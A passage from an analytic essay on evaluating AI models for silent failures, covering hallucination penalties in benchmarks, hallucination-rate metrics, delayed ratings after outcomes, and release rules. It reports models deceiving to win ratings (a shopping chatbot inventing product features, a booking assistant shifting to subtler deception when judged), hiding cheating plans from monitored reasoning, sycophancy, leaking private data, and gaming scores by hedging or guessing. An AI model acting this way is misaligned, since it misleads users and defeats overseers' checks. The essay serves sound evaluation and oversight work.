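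Yu and colleagues also replace occurrence scores with estimated rates, by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful or toxic content and 84.8% of those for sexual content. These figures look similar, but the inputs imply about 70 unrefused requests per million conversations for the first kind and 9,000 for the second. (The paper prints about 1,200 for the second, which doesn't match its own inputs.)

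With real quantities, a company can calculate the harm from failures that nobody noticed:

unnoticed harm = N × p × (1 − d) × s

In the earlier example of 2,000 rude replies and 30,000 subtle errors, users miss 800 of the rude replies and 28,800 of the errors. If each failure does equal harm, the missed errors do 36 times as much harm as the missed rude replies.

Leaving out the noticed failures makes sense only if noticing prevents the harm. It often does in a factory, where an inspector who finds a cracked part can remove it. Similarly, a user who spots a wrong answer about ibuprofen can ignore it. But an insult hurts because the user notices it, so all 2,000 rude replies should count.

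A team that sets its own scores can also manipulate them. If it installs a monitor for leaks and lowers the detection score from 9 to 4, the product of the scores falls from 144 to 64, even if just as many leaks reach their recipients. The lower score is fair if the monitor stops messages before they go out, but not if it only writes to a log that nobody reads. A company can check by planting leaks and counting how many the monitor stops.

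### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

Most tests of knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that doesn't know the answer therefore does better by guessing than by admitting it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is

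c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if c, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. Under ordinary marking, the same guess would score 0.6 on average.

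*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, reports how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Neither model was told of any penalty. The three right-hand columns show the points each model would earn per 100 questions under different marking schemes.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
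|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini under ordinary marking, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Counting complaints would probably widen its lead. If users noticed every refusal but only 4% of wrong answers, they would notice about 6 disappointing replies per 100 questions from o4-mini and 64 from GPT-5-mini.

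Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a different marking scheme would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. As a simple fix, they had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer every question twice, then decline to answer if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, the fix lowered all four scores, with Gemini's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, it raised all four, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

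Telling the models about the penalty helped even without the fix. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when it didn't know how its answers would be marked and 0.18 when it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9, without the fix, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment shows which version of a system a score would favour, but not what training on such scores would do, because nobody trained a model on them.

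Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to respect a stated threshold and still guess in ordinary use, because users hardly ever state one. A developer would also have to test the model on questions that don't include scoring rules, and set penalties to suit the subject, since a wrong load limit for a lift matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

Giving partial credit for cautious wording would be easy to exploit. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so users can learn something from a hedge, but not much. If hedging reduced the penalty for a wrong answer, a model could add "I may be mistaken" to everything, and users would learn nothing from the phrase. Measures of calibration, which compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, have a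 similar loophole. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

### Whether major benchmarks penalise wrong answers

Most of the influential benchmarks had not adopted such penalties when Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten of them in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge mark replies out of 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

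Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has since introduced a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the best model scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and only three scored above zero. In the current results, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 67. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the company changed the questions, but the change lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably real.

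With a penalty of 1, a model can still score well while guessing often. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro led an earlier ranking with a score of 13, although it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it failed to get right. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10, with fewer right answers (43% against 54%) but also fewer wrong ones. With a penalty of 3, Opus would have led with about −56, against −67 for Gemini. Because the penalty can change which model leads, a benchmark's designers need to explain their choice.

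Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall index of model intelligence. Version 4 of the index gave accuracy and the hallucination rate a weight of 6.25% each. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives accuracy 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. Another part of the index, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, still counts only right answers.

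The index defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that aren't right, including refusals, so a model can lose points by correctly answering questions it used to decline. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, and its net score of 67 implies that about 12% were wrong and 9% were declined or only partly right. Its hallucination rate is then 12/21, or 57%, and the accuracy and non-hallucination components add 0.10 × 79 + 0.05 × 42.9, or about 10.04 points, to the index. Suppose it stopped declining 1% of all the questions and answered them correctly instead. The number of wrong answers would stay the same, but the hallucination rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, and the components would add only 10.00 points. By contrast, the net score would rise from 67 to 68, as it should.

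A model could also get a perfect hallucination rate by declining every question, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that is unlikely to know more than the leading ones.

### Ratings given after the outcome

Penalizing wrong answers requires someone to know the right answer. People often learn only later whether advice was good, so *RLHS* trains a chatbot on ratings given after the consequences are known.

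In its main experiment, the chatbot advises a shopper on three products. It can see all their features, while the shopper has to ask. Another language model plays the shopper and decides what to buy. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper picks the better of two conversations straight after the chat. In the new method, it first learns something about the result, such as whether the television it bought has the 8K screen it needed. This result doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

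The researchers measured the true value of each conversation to the shopper. A purchase that lacked the required feature counted as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase counted as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true value fell, and the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

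In a further study, 200 people went shopping with one of two small chatbots, each trained on simulated ratings.

| Ratings used in training | Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to choose the better chatbot. On a separate set of tests unrelated to shopping, the chatbot trained on later ratings also hallucinated less than the original model, while ordinary RLHF made almost no difference.

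In a deployment described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), real users also often revised their ratings after acting on a model's answers, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance.

Delayed ratings still miss outcomes that the user never sees. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase wouldn't have known. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have too. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to discourage purchases or recommend expensive products. Delayed ratings also do little to help detect contextual leaks, because the person harmed is often not the user.

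### Reporting how much a search would have found

A team that improves its search will find more failures, and a manager who looks only at the count will think the product got worse. Suppose a team finds 200 failures in spring, and planted errors show that its search detects 20% of them. In autumn it finds 400 with a search that detects 50%. The count has doubled, but the estimated total has fallen from 1,000 to 800. The company should therefore publish the detection rate beside the count and judge the team by the estimated total.

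Uncertainty should count against a team that hardly searches. If reviewers find no failures in n random conversations and their detection rate is d, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/(n × d), with 95% confidence. For 300 conversations and a detection rate of 40%, this upper limit is 2.5%. A team can lower the limit by reading more conversations or getting better at spotting failures, but a team judged only by the number of failures it finds has a reason to avoid both.

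Yu and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks. They found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they cover, and they advise designers to list what their benchmarks leave out. They also propose treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do with bridges. Ulurmak and Kurban argue for reporting capability, behaviour under pressure and openness about governance separately, because a single safety score would let a good result for one hide a bad result for another.

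A team that chooses the planted errors itself can easily inflate its reported coverage by picking obvious ones. A separate group should write the errors and keep them secret until the search is over.

### Keeping the audit out of training

If training penalises whatever a monitor flags, a model can reduce the penalties by behaving better or by avoiding detection. Researchers saw both in the experiments with lie detectors. The simulated booking assistant switched to a subtler tactic when a judge removed its false claims from the training data. Similarly, if training penalises a model for writing in its reasoning that it plans to cheat, the model may leave the plan out of its reasoning and still cheat.

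One precaution is to use separate monitors for training and auditing. Engineers can still act on what the audit finds, for example by removing a training task that rewards cheating, as long as they measure the result on new conversations. This works less well if the two monitors are similar AI judges, because a model that has learned to evade one may also evade the other.

Even using the audit to choose between versions makes its score less reliable. Suppose a company audits 400 conversations from each of 20 versions of an assistant and releases the version with the best score. If every version actually fails in 5% of conversations, the chosen one will typically appear to fail in only about 3%, by luck alone. A fresh sample would give an estimate of about 5%, so the company should draw one before announcing an improvement.

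### What a model has to prove before release

A company can average its test results or require the model to pass each test separately. In an average, a more pleasant tone can make up for more wrong answers. Some of Artificial Analysis's tests prevent such trade-offs within a task. In one test of office work, a model gets zero for any task in which it breaks a rule, however much of the task it completes. In a test of legal work, a document gets zero if it contains a material hallucination. A release-blocking evaluation applies the same principle to the whole model. This principle also makes hiding a failure more valuable, because a material hallucination reduces a document's score to zero only if the judges catch it.

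The burden of proof matters as much as the choice of tests. Suppose a company blocks a new version only if its error rate is significantly worse than the old one's, and the rate rises from 8% to 12%, about as much as it did when researchers made GPT-4o warmer. With 200 questions for each version, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level nearly three times in four, and the company would release the worse version. This would be even more likely with a smaller test, so the rule favours teams that test less.

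The company could instead require the team to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate has risen by no more than one percentage point. A team with only 200 questions would have almost no chance of showing this. If the true error rate were still 8%, the team would need roughly 9,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of passing. Marking that many answers would be expensive if experts had to do it, but feasible for questions with known answers.

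The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released had slightly worse alignment scores, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. It would have passed a release rule that required proof of harm to block a model, but more tests would have been needed under a rule that required proof of safety.

### Release practice in late 2026

Developers have said that silent failures matter, but stating that principle doesn't commit them to blocking a release over such failures. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to let deception and hallucination block a launch. Its Model Spec of December 2025, as Kalai and colleagues note, ranks a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, but a company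 can publish such a score without letting it block a launch.

Anthropic's recent launches suggest that worse results on strategic behaviour don't automatically prevent a release. The company released Mythos 5.1 despite raising its estimate of catastrophic risk. It also released Mythos 5.2, even though recognising a test influenced that model's choices more often than it had influenced its predecessor's. Both decisions may have been reasonable, since a low risk can be acceptable and recognising a test isn't misconduct, but they look more like overall judgments than the result of a fixed limit.

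For sycophancy and leaks, the released models are some evidence of what the rules allow. The current models Pulipaka and colleagues tested often failed on sycophancy, and the agents Guo and colleagues tested often leaked private data. Both teams chose difficult cases, so the results don't show that these models should not have been released, but they do show that models with these weaknesses could pass whatever limits the developers set.

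### The cost of neglecting abuse

Experts and engineers who work on silent failures have less time for abuse and toxicity, which also hurt people. A severity score of 3 may suit a curt reply to a request for a recipe, but not a taunt aimed at a teenager who has just mentioned suicide. A company that scores all rude replies together would give both the same low priority. It should score such replies separately, according to who might receive them and what state that person might be in.

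A low failure rate can also be misleading. Rude replies may be rare because the company trains its models to be polite and filters their output. If managers drop these safeguards because the rate is low, the rudeness may return. When deciding whether to keep a safeguard, they need to estimate how often the failure would occur without it.

Automatic toxicity tests are cheap to run, so a company can keep them as release conditions and spend most of its additional expert time on less visible failures. This won't protect everyone, since filters miss sarcastic put-downs and some people who receive abuse will stop using the product. Their experiences belong in the random audits too, because unreported abuse is also a silent failure.
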